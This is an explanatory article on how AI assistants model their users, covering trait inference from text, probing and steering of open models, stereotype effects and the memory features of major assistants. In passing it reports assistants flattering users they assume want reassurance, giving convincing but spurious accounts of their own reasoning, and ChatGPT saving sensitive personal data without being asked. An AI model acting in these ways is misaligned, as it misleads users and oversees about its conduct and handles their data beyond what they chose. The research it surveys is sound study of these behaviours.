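# How AI assistants model and anticipate their users, and what this means for trust

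## What it means for an assistant to model its user

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a large language model trained to converse with and help people, together with the product around it. An assistant can infer things the user never stated from the wording of a question. In WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, one user asked a short question about the deadline for an MPhil, a research master's degree, in Hong Kong, without mentioning being a student. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) gave the question to a small open model, Qwen-7B, and asked it for the three most likely descriptions of the writer. The model assigned a probability of 0.6 to a student or someone helping a student, 0.3 to an educational adviser, and 0.1 to a person with a general interest in Hong Kong's universities.

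A user model is the information about a particular user that a system holds and can use to produce its answers. The guess about the MPhil question is a small piece of one, and it may be wrong, since an adviser could have typed the same words. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) write in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* that a user model records who the system takes the user to be, which need not match who the user is.

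### From predicting text to answering people

A language model computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the tokens so far, written p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁). During pre-training, the first phase of training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its internal numbers so that it assigns more probability to the token that really came next. To write, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

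At this stage, the network continues documents, so it may well follow a question with a list of further questions. Developers turn it into an assistant by laying out the input as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, then training it further on the assistant's side. As part of this process, people rate sample answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the language model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization* (2026) notes in its literature review that early versions of this method also kept the language model from drifting too far from its starting point. The reward model already predicts human reactions, but it predicts the judgement of a typical rater and has no information about the person who will later use the assistant.

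Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that this later training mostly refines one character, "the Assistant", out of the many the network learned to simulate in pre-training. They cite evidence that the network's internal features keep similar meanings through this training. If so, the network still has what it learned about writers in pre-training when it answers one. Anthropic says it is unsure whether its persona selection model is a complete account, and whether the account will still hold as the later training becomes more extensive.

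### Why prediction rewards inferring the writer

What people write next depends on what they know, want and believe, so a predictor that picks up on these things makes better predictions. Marks and colleagues illustrate this with a story partly written by a Claude model that had only been pre-trained. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. David's motives make that ending likely, which grammar alone would not.

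Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, measured the effect using an imagined encyclopedia with three equally common types of author. One type believes a set of propositions A, another believes a different set B, and the third believes everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article consists of ten propositions that its single author believes. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 of these articles without author labels. He then trained a simple classifier on the network's internal activity at the fifth token of an article, and it identified the author's type with 98% accuracy on new articles.

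That is close to the best possible result. If A and B are equally large and do not overlap, and each token is one proposition, an author who believes everything will by chance write five propositions in a row from the same set one time in sixteen. Nobody could distinguish these articles, about 2% of the total, from those of an author who believes only A or only B. The network also used this information. When Andreas set its starting state to the average for A-type articles, it produced A-type propositions 89% of the time. He claims much less for real models, which, in his words, "sometimes infer approximate, partial representations" of an author's beliefs and aims.

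### A worked example: novice or expert?

The same logic fits on the back of an envelope. Suppose that a user is either a novice or an expert, with equal probability, and that a certain technical phrase has probability 0.002 in a novice's message and 0.02 in an expert's. The phrase appears. By Bayes' rule, which says how far evidence should shift a belief,

P(expert | phrase) = (0.5 × 0.02) / (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.002) = 0.010 / 0.011 ≈ 0.91.

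The next step is easier to calculate with odds. An expert is ten times as likely to use the phrase as a non-expert, so the odds that the user is an expert rise from 1:1 to 10:1. A second, independent cue that favours an expert by 3 to 1 raises them to 30:1, which is a probability of 30/31, or about 0.97.

Inferring the type of user also improves prediction. Before any cue, the probability of the technical phrase was 0.011, the average over the two types. After the phrase has appeared once, the probability that the same user will produce another equally telling phrase is about 0.018 (0.91 × 0.02 plus 0.09 × 0.002). A predictor that ignored the writer would stay at 0.011 and lose accuracy whenever an expert kept writing like an expert. Training a network to predict text therefore favors tracking expertise, even if no one specifies that as a goal.

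Two of the assumptions are fragile. The first is that the cues are independent, meaning that once the type of user is fixed, one cue does not make the other more likely. A novice who pastes in an error message may supply five technical phrases at once, which together are little more evidence than one. The second is the even starting odds, which overstate how common experts were in at least one study. In *ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026), 40 students put 1,270 questions to a chatbot on tasks in chemistry, computer science and business, and rated their own expertise for each question. They rated themselves novices on 651 questions and experts on only 45. With those counts as the starting odds, the same technical phrase raises the chance of an expert to just 0.41, and the second cue raises it to 0.67. Park and colleagues also warn that experts may simplify a question to save time, while novices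 may borrow terms they do not fully understand.

The calculation illustrates the logic of the inference and does not describe what the network literally computes. Researchers have made the comparison since at least 2021, when *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* treated a model's ability to pick up a task from examples as inference about a hidden variable. How closely real models follow Bayes' rule depends on the model and the task. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models followed it more closely. *BayesBench* (2026) tracked the predictions of seven open models as evidence arrived over several turns, and found that some of the larger models became far more certain on a coin task than the evidence allowed.

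In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) used a task closer to user modelling. A simulated user chooses among three flights in each of five rounds, following fixed but hidden preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price, and the model has to recommend the flight that the user will like. Gemma-2 9B, a small open model, matched the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian adviser about a third of the time, roughly what chance would produce. After training on that adviser's recommendations it matched 84% of them, and a version trained on the users' true choices matched 69%. The near-chance score is weak evidence about current assistants, because the model is far less capable than they are and tables of flight data are very different from ordinary prose. It does show that pre-training on text does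 not guarantee that a model will update its beliefs about a user in an orderly way.

### Where a user model can sit

As an assistant's neural network processes a conversation, it computes long lists of numbers that can contain information about the user. Researchers can read some user characteristics from these numbers with linear probes (simple classifiers trained for the purpose). They can also alter the network's representation of those characteristics by steering, which pushes the numbers in a chosen direction. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) did both with an open Llama 2 chat model in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. When asked about transport to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set its internal representation of the user to low socioeconomic status, it answered the same question by saying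 that there were no direct flights. An ordinary user could not have seen what had changed.

Many products save notes about a user and supply them to the assistant in later conversations. This saved memory is separate from the network's activity, which has to build up again each time from the text the network is given. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes memory, which preserves information, from a user model in a narrower sense, which is the information the system uses to make a decision. For example, a stored preference for vegetarian food may never be retrieved, or it may reach the assistant without changing the list of restaurants it suggests.

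An assistant can also state its inferences when someone asks, like the 0.6 for a student in the opening example. These inferences are the easiest to obtain and the hardest to interpret, because they are themselves generated text. Chen and colleagues built their dashboard partly because language models give convincing but spurious accounts of how they reached an answer.

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, compared probes of a model's network activity with the model's own statements in games with hidden information, such as an opponent's card. The probes gave more accurate estimates for four of the five hidden quantities. Because a probe has the advantage of learning from the right answers, the researchers also trained an equally simple classifier on the raw game record. It came close to the probe for only one quantity, the opponent's fixed strategy.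 Nobody has shown that the gap is as wide for facts about users, but the result is a good reason to doubt that an assistant's description of its user is complete. Stated inferences can still help predict a model's replies. Across 300 requests for advice in *Social Priors* (2026), what a model said about the user correlated moderately (0.31) with how much validation its reply offered, though the correlation fell to about zero in one deliberately retrained variant.

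### Attributes, states and reactions

Attributes, such as age and native language, last from one conversation to the next. States, such as frustration or wanting reassurance after a quarrel, can be gone by the next message. A reaction is what the user would think, say or do after a given answer, so it depends on the person and the moment as well as the answer. For example, the MPhil applicant might welcome a bare date today but resent the same answer tomorrow, when the deadline has passed.

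Attributes and states are not always easy to separate. Park and colleagues note that expertise, which sounds like an attribute, can vary from question to question within one subject. The thirteen user "attributes" that Holmov and colleagues list for their experiments include continent and education, but also interaction style and the user's intent, which one message can change. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) treats even identity as a state. Its experiments compare a simulated person who has one fixed trait, such as scepticism toward institutions, with one whose identity is computed anew for each context.

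The distinction matters because some errors last longer than others. A wrong guess that a user is frustrated harms one reply, but if the assistant saves it as a fact about the user, it can affect answers for months. Reactions are harder to check than either passing moods or lasting facts, since users don't type much of what they think and feel in response. For *ThoughtTrace* (2026), researchers asked people to report their thoughts during real conversations with AI systems, and leading language models had difficulty inferring those thoughts.

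### Four questions that run together

To say that an assistant "knows" its user can mean at least four things. The first is that the system holds information about the user. For the MPhil applicant, this means that "probably a student" is somewhere in the system. The second is that the system can predict more accurately with that information, for example that the applicant's next question will be about fees. The third is that it uses the information when it answers, perhaps by adding a note on references. The fourth is that it understands the person. This requires more than the other three, and the debate about it centres on theory of mind, the ability to explain and predict behaviour by ascribing beliefs, wishes and feelings.

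The answers to these questions can differ for the same model, which may hold useful information but fail to act on it well. In Sobotka and colleagues' games, the models would have scored better in about 95% of cases if they had acted optimally on the estimates that probes found inside them. Tsvilodub and colleagues similarly found that, in the model trained on users' true flight choices, internal activity contained more information about the user's preferences than the recommendations reflected.

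An assistant can just as easily use a belief about its user that is inaccurate. The Hawaii answer changed because researchers had planted a belief about the user's income, and a false belief would have changed it too. A system can also predict a person quite well without any information specific to that person, because most people who receive a clear answer to a short question say thanks or leave. On the question of understanding, Cheng and colleagues say that a model's "assumptions" is shorthand and doesn't imply cognitive abilities. The sections below cover what assistants hold about their users, what they can predict, whether prediction amounts to understanding, how the information changes answers, and finally trust.

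## What an assistant infers about a user during a conversation

Researchers can study what an assistant infers about its user by asking the model to guess facts about a writer and checking the guesses. This works with any model that answers questions, but it shows only what the model can infer when asked. Researchers can also measure the network's internal activity during a conversation. Outsiders can do that only with open-weight models, whose developers publish the network.

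### Guessing traits from text

In 2024, researchers gave GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, essays from 2012 profiles on the dating site OkCupid. They asked it to name each writer's gender, ethnicity, education, sexuality or age group from about 300 words. They removed profiles whose essays contained words that disclosed the writer's gender, then checked the model's guesses against the remaining profiles.

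| Trait | Always giving the commonest answer | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50% | 86% |
| Ethnicity | 60% | 82% |
| Education (college or not) | 56% | 79% |
| Sexuality | 93% | 67% |
| Age (up to 30, or older) | 53% | 66% |

GPT-3.5 would have done better on sexuality by answering "straight" every time. It beat the accuracy baseline on age but was too confident. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between each probability and the outcome (1 for the right label, 0 for the others). A 50:50 guess between two labels scores 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, while putting 90% on the wrong label scores 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62. GPT-3.5 scored 0.53 for age, slightly worse than the 0.50 from using each label's share of the population as its probability. Rescaling its probabilities to match how often it was right improved the score to 0.31, so its guesses contained information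 about age.

The researchers chose these traits because datasets record them. They thought a writer's beliefs, personality and credulity mattered more, but those are harder to check. Whether a user wants reassurance is also harder to check, and Cheng and colleagues link flattery to the assumption that a user wants reassurance.

GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and current models can sometimes name the writer of a text. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, on 15,136 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. The model named the right reviewer for 55% of them, without web access, a list of candidates or other samples of the person's writing. Neither the reviews nor their authorship had ever been public, so it could not have memorised the answers.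 The researchers mostly avoided consumer products because, in an early run, a coding tool had quoted the account holder's email address while attributing a text that this person had written. Products like this can give a model information about the user that it then appears to have inferred.

How well a model can recognize a user from their writing depends on how much of that person's writing was in the training data. Fable 5.2 identified the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments, and 69% when the commenter had posted more than 500 times in the past year. Claude Opus 5.5 identified who wrote 92% of stories by writers it rated as very familiar, but fewer than 2% of texts by people it rated as completely unfamiliar. When a user has published little, a model has to rely on cues such as vocabulary, tone and subject.

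Cues in a user's writing can mislead an assistant. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers about happiness to labels giving each student's age and gender. The students were 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old wrote formally and cautiously, and the 45-year-old joked about hockey tickets. Random matching gets a third right on average. Claude Fable 5 got 94% right, Gemini 3.1 Pro 76% and GPT-5.6 Sol 63%. Grok 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4 got between 23% and 35%, though their average stated confidence ranged from 73% to 88%.

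When Lee withheld the labels and asked for an age, even Fable 5 was right about the 17-year-old only 26% of the time, counting any estimate within three years or any range that included 17. Picking the youngest of three known people is far easier than estimating a stranger's age, and an assistant meeting a new user has no list of candidates. Lee used only three answers and chose them to defy stereotype, so the scores don't show how often models misjudge age in general. They do suggest that the weaker models took formal writing as a sign of maturity. Telling the models that writers adapt their style to their audience, as students do for a teacher, raised one model's accuracy by 21 points but did not detectably help the three weakest.

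Models also do worse on ordinary conversations than the dating profile results might suggest. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) asked Kimi K2.6, a large open model, to infer seven traits of a user from a single conversation. The conversations came from PRISM, which contains 8,011 conversations between chatbots and 1,500 people from 75 countries who reported their own demographics. The model did better than always guessing the largest group on only two traits, gender (59% against 50%) and English proficiency (70% against 59%). On education it scored 33% against 60%. These are micro-averaged F1 scores, which equal the share of correct guesses when the model makes one guess per conversation.

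Kimi might have done better with extended reasoning, which the researchers turned off to save computing costs. In one of Desai and colleagues' tests, Fable 5.2's accuracy on Reddit users it rated a little familiar rose from 8% at low reasoning effort to 38% at maximum effort. But recalling a half-familiar writer is a different task from guessing a stranger's education, and the material the model is given probably matters more than reasoning. People write dating profiles to describe themselves, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about an election may reveal very little in one conversation.

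Users reveal more about themselves over many conversations. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) contrasts search logs, which consist of fragmentary keywords, with chat logs, where people reflect at length on their work, relationships and health.

### Reading traits from the network's activity

A model may infer a trait without ever mentioning it, so Chen and colleagues (2024) examined the internals of Llama 2 Chat 13B, an open model from Meta. They needed many conversations with users whose traits were known. Because such data are scarce, they had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat play the users, instructing them to write as, for example, an adolescent or a college-educated person. The released data contain between 2,900 and 4,500 conversations per trait. To check the labels, they used GPT-4 to classify the conversations, and its answers matched the intended age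 group for 88% of them, the gender for 93% and the socioeconomic status for 95%.

The researchers then added the start of a sentence to each conversation, "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the network's activity at the last word. At each layer of this model, the activity is a list of 5,120 numbers, x. A linear probe has an equally long list of weights, θ, for each category, such as "adolescent", and computes

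p = σ(⟨x, θ⟩), where ⟨x, θ⟩ = x₁θ₁ + x₂θ₂ + … and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The sum can be any number, and σ turns it into a probability between 0 and 1. For example, with three numbers instead of 5,120, x = (2, −1, 0.5) and θ = (1, 0.5, −1) give 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1. Since σ(1) ≈ 0.73, the probe gives a 73% probability that the user is an adolescent. Training adjusts θ until the probabilities fit the known labels, and the researchers then test the probe on conversations that were not used in training.

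On those conversations, the probes were right 98% of the time for age, 97% for socioeconomic status, 96% for education and 94% for gender. A linear probe can only weight numbers and add them up, so the activity must encode these traits in a simple form. However, the added sentence prompts the network to infer the trait, which it might not do otherwise. Chen and colleagues also trained probes on the activity at the end of the user's message, without that sentence, and these were right 91% to 96% of the time.

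### What the wording alone gives away

These accuracies mean little unless we know how well a program could do without access to the network. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a simple classifier on the text of the same conversations, using only the frequencies of single words, pairs of neighbouring words and strings of two to four characters.

| Trait | Chance | Wording alone | Probe after the added sentence | Probe at the end of the user's message |
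|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The network's activity carries traces of the words in the conversation, because the conversation is its input. If the role-played teenagers keep bringing up homework, a probe can score well by detecting the trace of "homework", even if nothing in the network represents "this user is a teenager". High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the network has formed a picture of the user.

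Garg measures what a probe adds by the share of the headroom it covers:

U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Here the floor is the accuracy from wording alone, and the ceiling is the best possible accuracy, which Garg sets to 1. The rounded figures for gender give (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.25, so the probe achieves a quarter of the possible improvement over wording alone. Because that possible improvement is only eight points, an error of two points in either accuracy could reduce the result to zero, so Garg relies on the raw comparison in the table.

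The wording classifier relied partly on the style of the model that played the user. When Garg trained it on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama 2 Chat's, accuracy fell to 0.90 for socioeconomic status, 0.88 for age and 0.76 for gender. A probe trained on the same material could learn the same stylistic cues. This may partly explain why the age probe agreed with the labels ten points more often than GPT-4 did when it read the conversations, although training on thousands of labelled examples also gives a classifier other advantages.

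Garg concludes only that these accuracies cannot settle whether Llama 2 Chat has a user model. Any inference about a stranger has to start from their wording, so even a network that does represent age may not beat a good wording classifier on the kind of text the classifier was trained on. A fairer test is transfer, in which researchers train a probe on one kind of text and apply it to another with different telltale words. Garg's reanalysis of published probes for whether a statement is true gives an example. A wording classifier trained on comparisons of numbers was at chance (0.49) on statements about Spanish translations, while the probes, trained on the same comparisons, reached 0.97.

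The closest equivalent for users comes from a follow-up to the Llama 2 study, *What Kind of User Are You?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which applied probes trained on role-played conversations to Reddit comments by real people. Without further training, the probes matched the writers' self-reported gender 89.5% of the time. This is evidence that the probes had learned something more general than patterns specific to role-playing models. The evidence would be stronger with a comparison to a classifier that uses only the wording, also trained on role-play and tested on Reddit, because men and women may also differ in the topics they discuss there.

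Conversations with chatbots have proved harder. Neplenbroek and colleagues trained probes on PRISM and a second collection of real conversations, using two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B. They scored the probes by macro-averaged F1, which has a maximum of 100 and weights every group equally. The best probes scored about 40 when choosing among all the groups and about 70 when choosing between two groups of equal size. They did best on English proficiency, as Kimi had. In the dashboard study by Chen and colleagues, the probes' average accuracy for 19 real users rose from about 55% to about 80% as the conversations went on, though seeing the readings may have changed how people wrote.

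For privacy, it hardly matters whether a probe detects a concept or only traces of words. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) describes an estimator that guessed the ages of 300 synthetic authors from the numbers a Qwen model carried forward as it read their comments. Its average error was 6.6 years, compared with 11.3 for always guessing the median. The estimator never saw the comments themselves, so someone who obtained only the stored numbers could still learn about the writer.

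### What steering adds

Steering tests whether the network's activity affects its answers. Chen and colleagues took the weights θ from the probes they had trained at the end of the user's message. While Llama 2 Chat was answering a question, they added a multiple of those weights to its activity at layers 20 to 29, out of 40:

x′ = x + Nθ.

If θ has length 1, the probe's sum ⟨x, θ⟩ goes up by exactly N. With N = 8, a probe's estimate of the probability of a college education would rise from 1% (a sum of about −4.6) to 97% (a sum of about 3.4).

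The researchers tried this on 30 questions per trait and used GPT-4 to judge whether the answers suited the intended users. Depending on the trait, the answers were judged suitable for 93% to 100% of the questions. A push of this kind produced the answer that denied there were direct flights to Hawaii.

A wording classifier cannot explain the steering result, because the wording of the question stayed the same. The later layers responded to the direction that the probe had found, and the answers changed roughly as they would if that direction represented a trait of the user. Garg's method does not test whether the network uses the direction causally, so the criticism of the probe accuracies does not undermine the steering result.

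The 93% success rate is based on 28 successes in 30 questions, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 79% to 98%. GPT-4 also learned from much the same kind of text as Llama 2 Chat, and probably shares many of its stereotypes. It may therefore accept a cheaper suggestion as right for a poorer user because both models associate the two, regardless of what such users would want.

The size of the push is a more serious problem, since an ordinary conversation may never move the activity that far. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) steered three other open models by the same method, using increasing values of N. The answers featured the user's demographic group more and more, until they consisted of nothing but the group's name. A push that strong inserts a word into the answer, and at lower strengths it is hard to tell whether the push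 makes the model treat the user as a woman or just makes it mention women.

To make a full case that an assistant models its user, researchers must also show that what the user writes affects the direction inside the network. In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen and colleagues examined both this link and the later one, from the direction to the model's answer, in several open models. They used causal mediation analysis, which tests whether one thing affects another through a third. For the first link, they measured how the probe readings changed with the user's traits and when they deleted a single word. For the second, they steered the models on 120 requests and compared the answers with the models' answers when the prompt stated the trait outright.

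Their poster reports that steering and stating the trait had the same effects on the answers. As they gradually raised the model's representation of the user's socioeconomic status, the prices of the items it suggested rose in steps. The comparison with a stated trait partly addresses the worry about overly strong steering, because the steering had the same effects as something a real user could type.

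The first link still rests on role-played conversations, so Garg's objection applies to it. Chen and colleagues themselves call the analysis delicate because it involves reading subtle cues amid confounding variables. They also had to drop non-binary users because the generated conversations and the resulting classifiers confused gender identity with sexual orientation. Role-played users can evidently differ considerably from the people they represent.

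### Stereotyped cues and stated identity

*Reading Between the Prompts* instead built 14,000 conversations from templates, which let the researchers control every cue. The simulated user opens with either a neutral greeting or one that states a trait, such as being 16 years old. Six more messages follow about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Some items are neutral, such as bread or watching movies, and others are stereotypical, such as miso soup for Asian users or beer for men. The models tested were Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

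Neplenbroek and colleagues trained their probes only on the opening greetings, with a category for "no information", so the training data never paired a food or hobby with a group. A wording classifier trained on the same greetings would have learned nothing about miso soup, so if the soup shifts the probe's reading, the association comes from the network. This design avoids much of Garg's objection.

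The probes' readings shifted with stereotyped content even when users had stated nothing about themselves. Gemma's probe classified users as Asian in 7.4% of neutral conversations and in 98.8% of those with stereotypically Asian content. For Llama, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%. The probes are less reliable on text so unlike their training data, and in neutral conversations the age readings for both models drifted towards "child". The difference between neutral and stereotyped conversations is therefore more informative than the absolute percentages.

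Direct questions would have revealed almost none of this. When the simulated user asked "What is my race?" or a similar question about another trait, the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. Less direct requests revealed more. When the user asked for a story about a festival from their own culture after a conversation with stereotypically Asian content, Llama described Korean street food and K-pop.

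Stating an identity makes a model more likely to infer it correctly, but doesn't guarantee that it will. The researchers also measured how well the models retained the stated identity by comparing the probabilities that each model assigned to the names of the different groups. When the later messages were neutral, the user's stated age group still had the highest probability in about 90% of conversations after six rounds. For gender, the figure for Gemma fell to 69%.

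When later messages fit a stereotype of a group other than the one the user had stated, the probes sometimes identified the stereotyped group instead. For users who had said they were white or non-binary, for example, Gemma's probe identified the stereotyped group in 56% to 74% of conversations and the stated group in only 24% to 39%. Llama's probe identified the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. These shifts affected the models' answers less consistently. When users made requests for which their gender mattered, only Gemma mentioned the stereotyped gender more often across all combinations of genders, by 8 to 26 percentage points.

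Hobbies tend to occur together, as do the technical phrases in a pasted error message. A network that treated hobbies as independent cues could let them outweigh what a user plainly states. Six hobbies that are each three times as common among women as among men would then multiply to odds of 3⁶, or 729 to 1, that the user is a woman. Neplenbroek and colleagues did not test whether this explains their results. Their simulated users also produced six stereotypes in a row, many of them specific to the United States, which few real people would do.

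The researchers then tried steering as a remedy, and it was better at correcting wrong guesses about users than at stopping the models from guessing. When they steered the models towards the identity a user had stated, it became the most likely group in more than 77% of conversations, despite the stereotyped content. When users had stated no identity, the researchers steered towards "no information", but the answers to indirect requests then mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

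### What remains untested in closed models

These probing and steering results come from open models, mostly with between 7 and 13 billion parameters. Outside researchers cannot repeat the experiments on Claude, GPT or Gemini. Desai and colleagues, like Lee, worked only from these models' answers. Their tests show what some closed models can infer about a user on request, but not whether the models form a picture of the user without being asked. It is also unknown whether researchers could steer such a picture along a direction inside the model, or whether contrary cues would override an identity the user had stated.

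Results from open models may not hold for more capable models. On the same set of conference reviews, Fable 5.2 named 55% of the authors, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only open model Desai and colleagues tried, named 5%. A more capable model may draw finer inferences from a hobby or a turn of phrase, but it may also be better at keeping to what the user has told it.

Researchers could test some of this on closed models, whose internal activity they can't see, by running the templated conversations and ending with requests like the festival story. If a model refused to guess the user's race, that would be weak evidence that it had assumed nothing, because the open models rarely named the stereotyped group when asked directly, even when their internal activity pointed to it.

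## What assistants store about users, and what users can see and correct

An assistant's memory feature saves some information about the user as text after a conversation ends. Users can read at least part of this text, but they cannot see the activity of the neural network itself.

### How memory works

ChatGPT's first memory feature, launched in April 2024, lets the model save short notes about the user. The model does this by calling a tool, a program named "bio" (Dash, Wu and colleagues, *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, 2026). Suppose a user types "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July", an example from *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 post on how the feature has changed. The model calls the tool with a note about the trip, and the product saves the note with the user's account. When the user later opens a new conversation, the product adds saved notes to the text the model reads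 before answering. The model processes them much as if the user had typed them again.

A saved note changes the model's input, whereas retraining changes the network's weights w, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Without memory, the assistant draws its answer from p(answer | message; w), and with memory it draws from p(answer | notes, message; w). Retraining replaces w with new weights w′ for everyone who uses the model. A note can take effect in the next conversation, affects only one account, and has no effect once the product leaves it out of the input.

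A fact saved as a note can also be used to train the model. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models, unless the user has turned this off. Deleting a note does not undo training that has already used it.

Saved notes go out of date. In OpenAI's example, a user asks about dinner in Singapore, flies home, and weeks later gets a list of all-night restaurants in Singapore. In April 2025 the company added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that goes through past chats and writes an account of the user, even if the user hasn't asked it to remember anything. The version released in June 2026 also updates that account as time passes, so that "going to Singapore in July" becomes "went to Singapore in July 2026". OpenAI reports that, in its own tests, the new system recalls facts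 about users more reliably.

An assistant can also search old conversations when it needs them to answer a question. In this method, called retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. Claude's memory feature originally worked only this way. Simon Willison, a programmer who examined the feature in September 2025, found that each conversation began with no profile of the user and that the model searched the raw chats when asked.

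### What the main assistants keep

ChatGPT can now draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the plan and region. Users see a summary they can correct, and sometimes a list of sources under an answer. OpenAI warns that the summary may omit details and that the source list may not show everything that shaped a response. Some users can switch back to the older list of separate entries.

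Removing a fact from ChatGPT takes several steps, because copies can be in the summary, the saved entries, the original chat, a file and a connected app. Users have to delete a chat and any saved entry made from it separately. The option "Don't mention this again" reduces later references to a fact without deleting its source. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted entries for up to 30 days.

Claude now saves notes by topic during the conversation. Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, describes them as short files that users can read, edit or delete one at a time. The feature is on by default for individual accounts. Claude doesn't save information about health, ethnicity, religion, politics and similar subjects unless the user opts in, and it then shows a notice each time it does. It doesn't save some information, such as criminal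 history and immigration status, even if the user asks it to.

The change weakened one control. Under the older system, which some business customers still have, deleting a conversation also removed its content from Claude's summary of the user. In the new system, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, deleting a conversation leaves the entries in place until the user deletes them separately.

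Google's Gemini keeps facts that users enter or ask it to remember, such as not owning a car. It usually labels answers that used them, though Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* warns that the label is occasionally wrong. Gemini also learns from past chats. Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* (2025) announced this as a setting that is on by default. The setting stays on even for users who tap "Not now" when Gemini offers to connect their other Google apps, according to Android Central's *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence*.

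Assistants can also use memory to choose advertisements. OpenAI began testing ads in the United States in February 2026, for adults on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan, Go. If ad personalisation is on, past chats and memory can influence which ads a person sees, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*. Users can turn personalisation off, and the choice of ads then depends only on the current chat and basic context such as general location. OpenAI says that ads do not affect ChatGPT's answers, that none appear near conversations about health or politics, and that advertisers receive only totals such as views and clicks. It did not initially offer personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

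To keep ads away from minors, OpenAI also estimates users' ages from signals such as when they use ChatGPT and what they discuss. That estimate is also a user model, though it wasn't built to answer questions.

Less public information is available about the other two assistants. Anthropic's help page on memory does not mention advertising. According to Terms.Law (2026), a website that publishes automated assessments of privacy terms, Google says it does not currently use Gemini chats to show ads. This account is second-hand, and "currently" does not rule out a later change.

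### What ChatGPT saved about 65 people

Company pages describe what a memory feature is meant to save. Dash and colleagues studied what ChatGPT actually saved, using the GDPR, the EU data protection law that gives people the right to a copy of the data a company holds about them. They recruited regular ChatGPT users through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 80 of them requested and donated their histories. Each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. Sixty-five of them had memory entries, 2,050 in total. The entries came from 1,058 conversations containing 22,971 user messages, or about one entry for every eleven messages in those conversations.

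The researchers searched the message before each entry for words such as "remember", "save" or "add to memory". They found them in 84 cases, or 4%, and concluded that ChatGPT had created the other 96% without being asked. The search could have miscounted requests. The terms they list are all English, while 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages, and "I remember my first job" contains a listed word without being a request. But even if the search had missed four out of every five requests, about 80% of the entries would still be unrequested. OpenAI's documentation says ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked.

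According to the same documentation, ChatGPT should not save sensitive information unless the user asks. Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label each entry using the GDPR's definitions. It labelled 28% of entries as containing personal data, most often names and details of a person's economic, social or cultural identity, and 7% as containing data in the law's specially protected categories, such as health and religion. More than half of the participants had at least one entry in a protected category, and 35% had at least one about their health. About 140 entries contained protected data, but only 84 entries of any kind followed a detected request, so at least 50 or so of the protected ones were probably saved without a request.

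These labels are rough. When two of the researchers labelled 100 entries by hand, they agreed with each other 88% of the time and with GPT-4o only 74% of the time. The 28% may also be too low under the GDPR, which counts any information about an identifiable person as personal data. That arguably covers nearly everything in a memory tied to an account.

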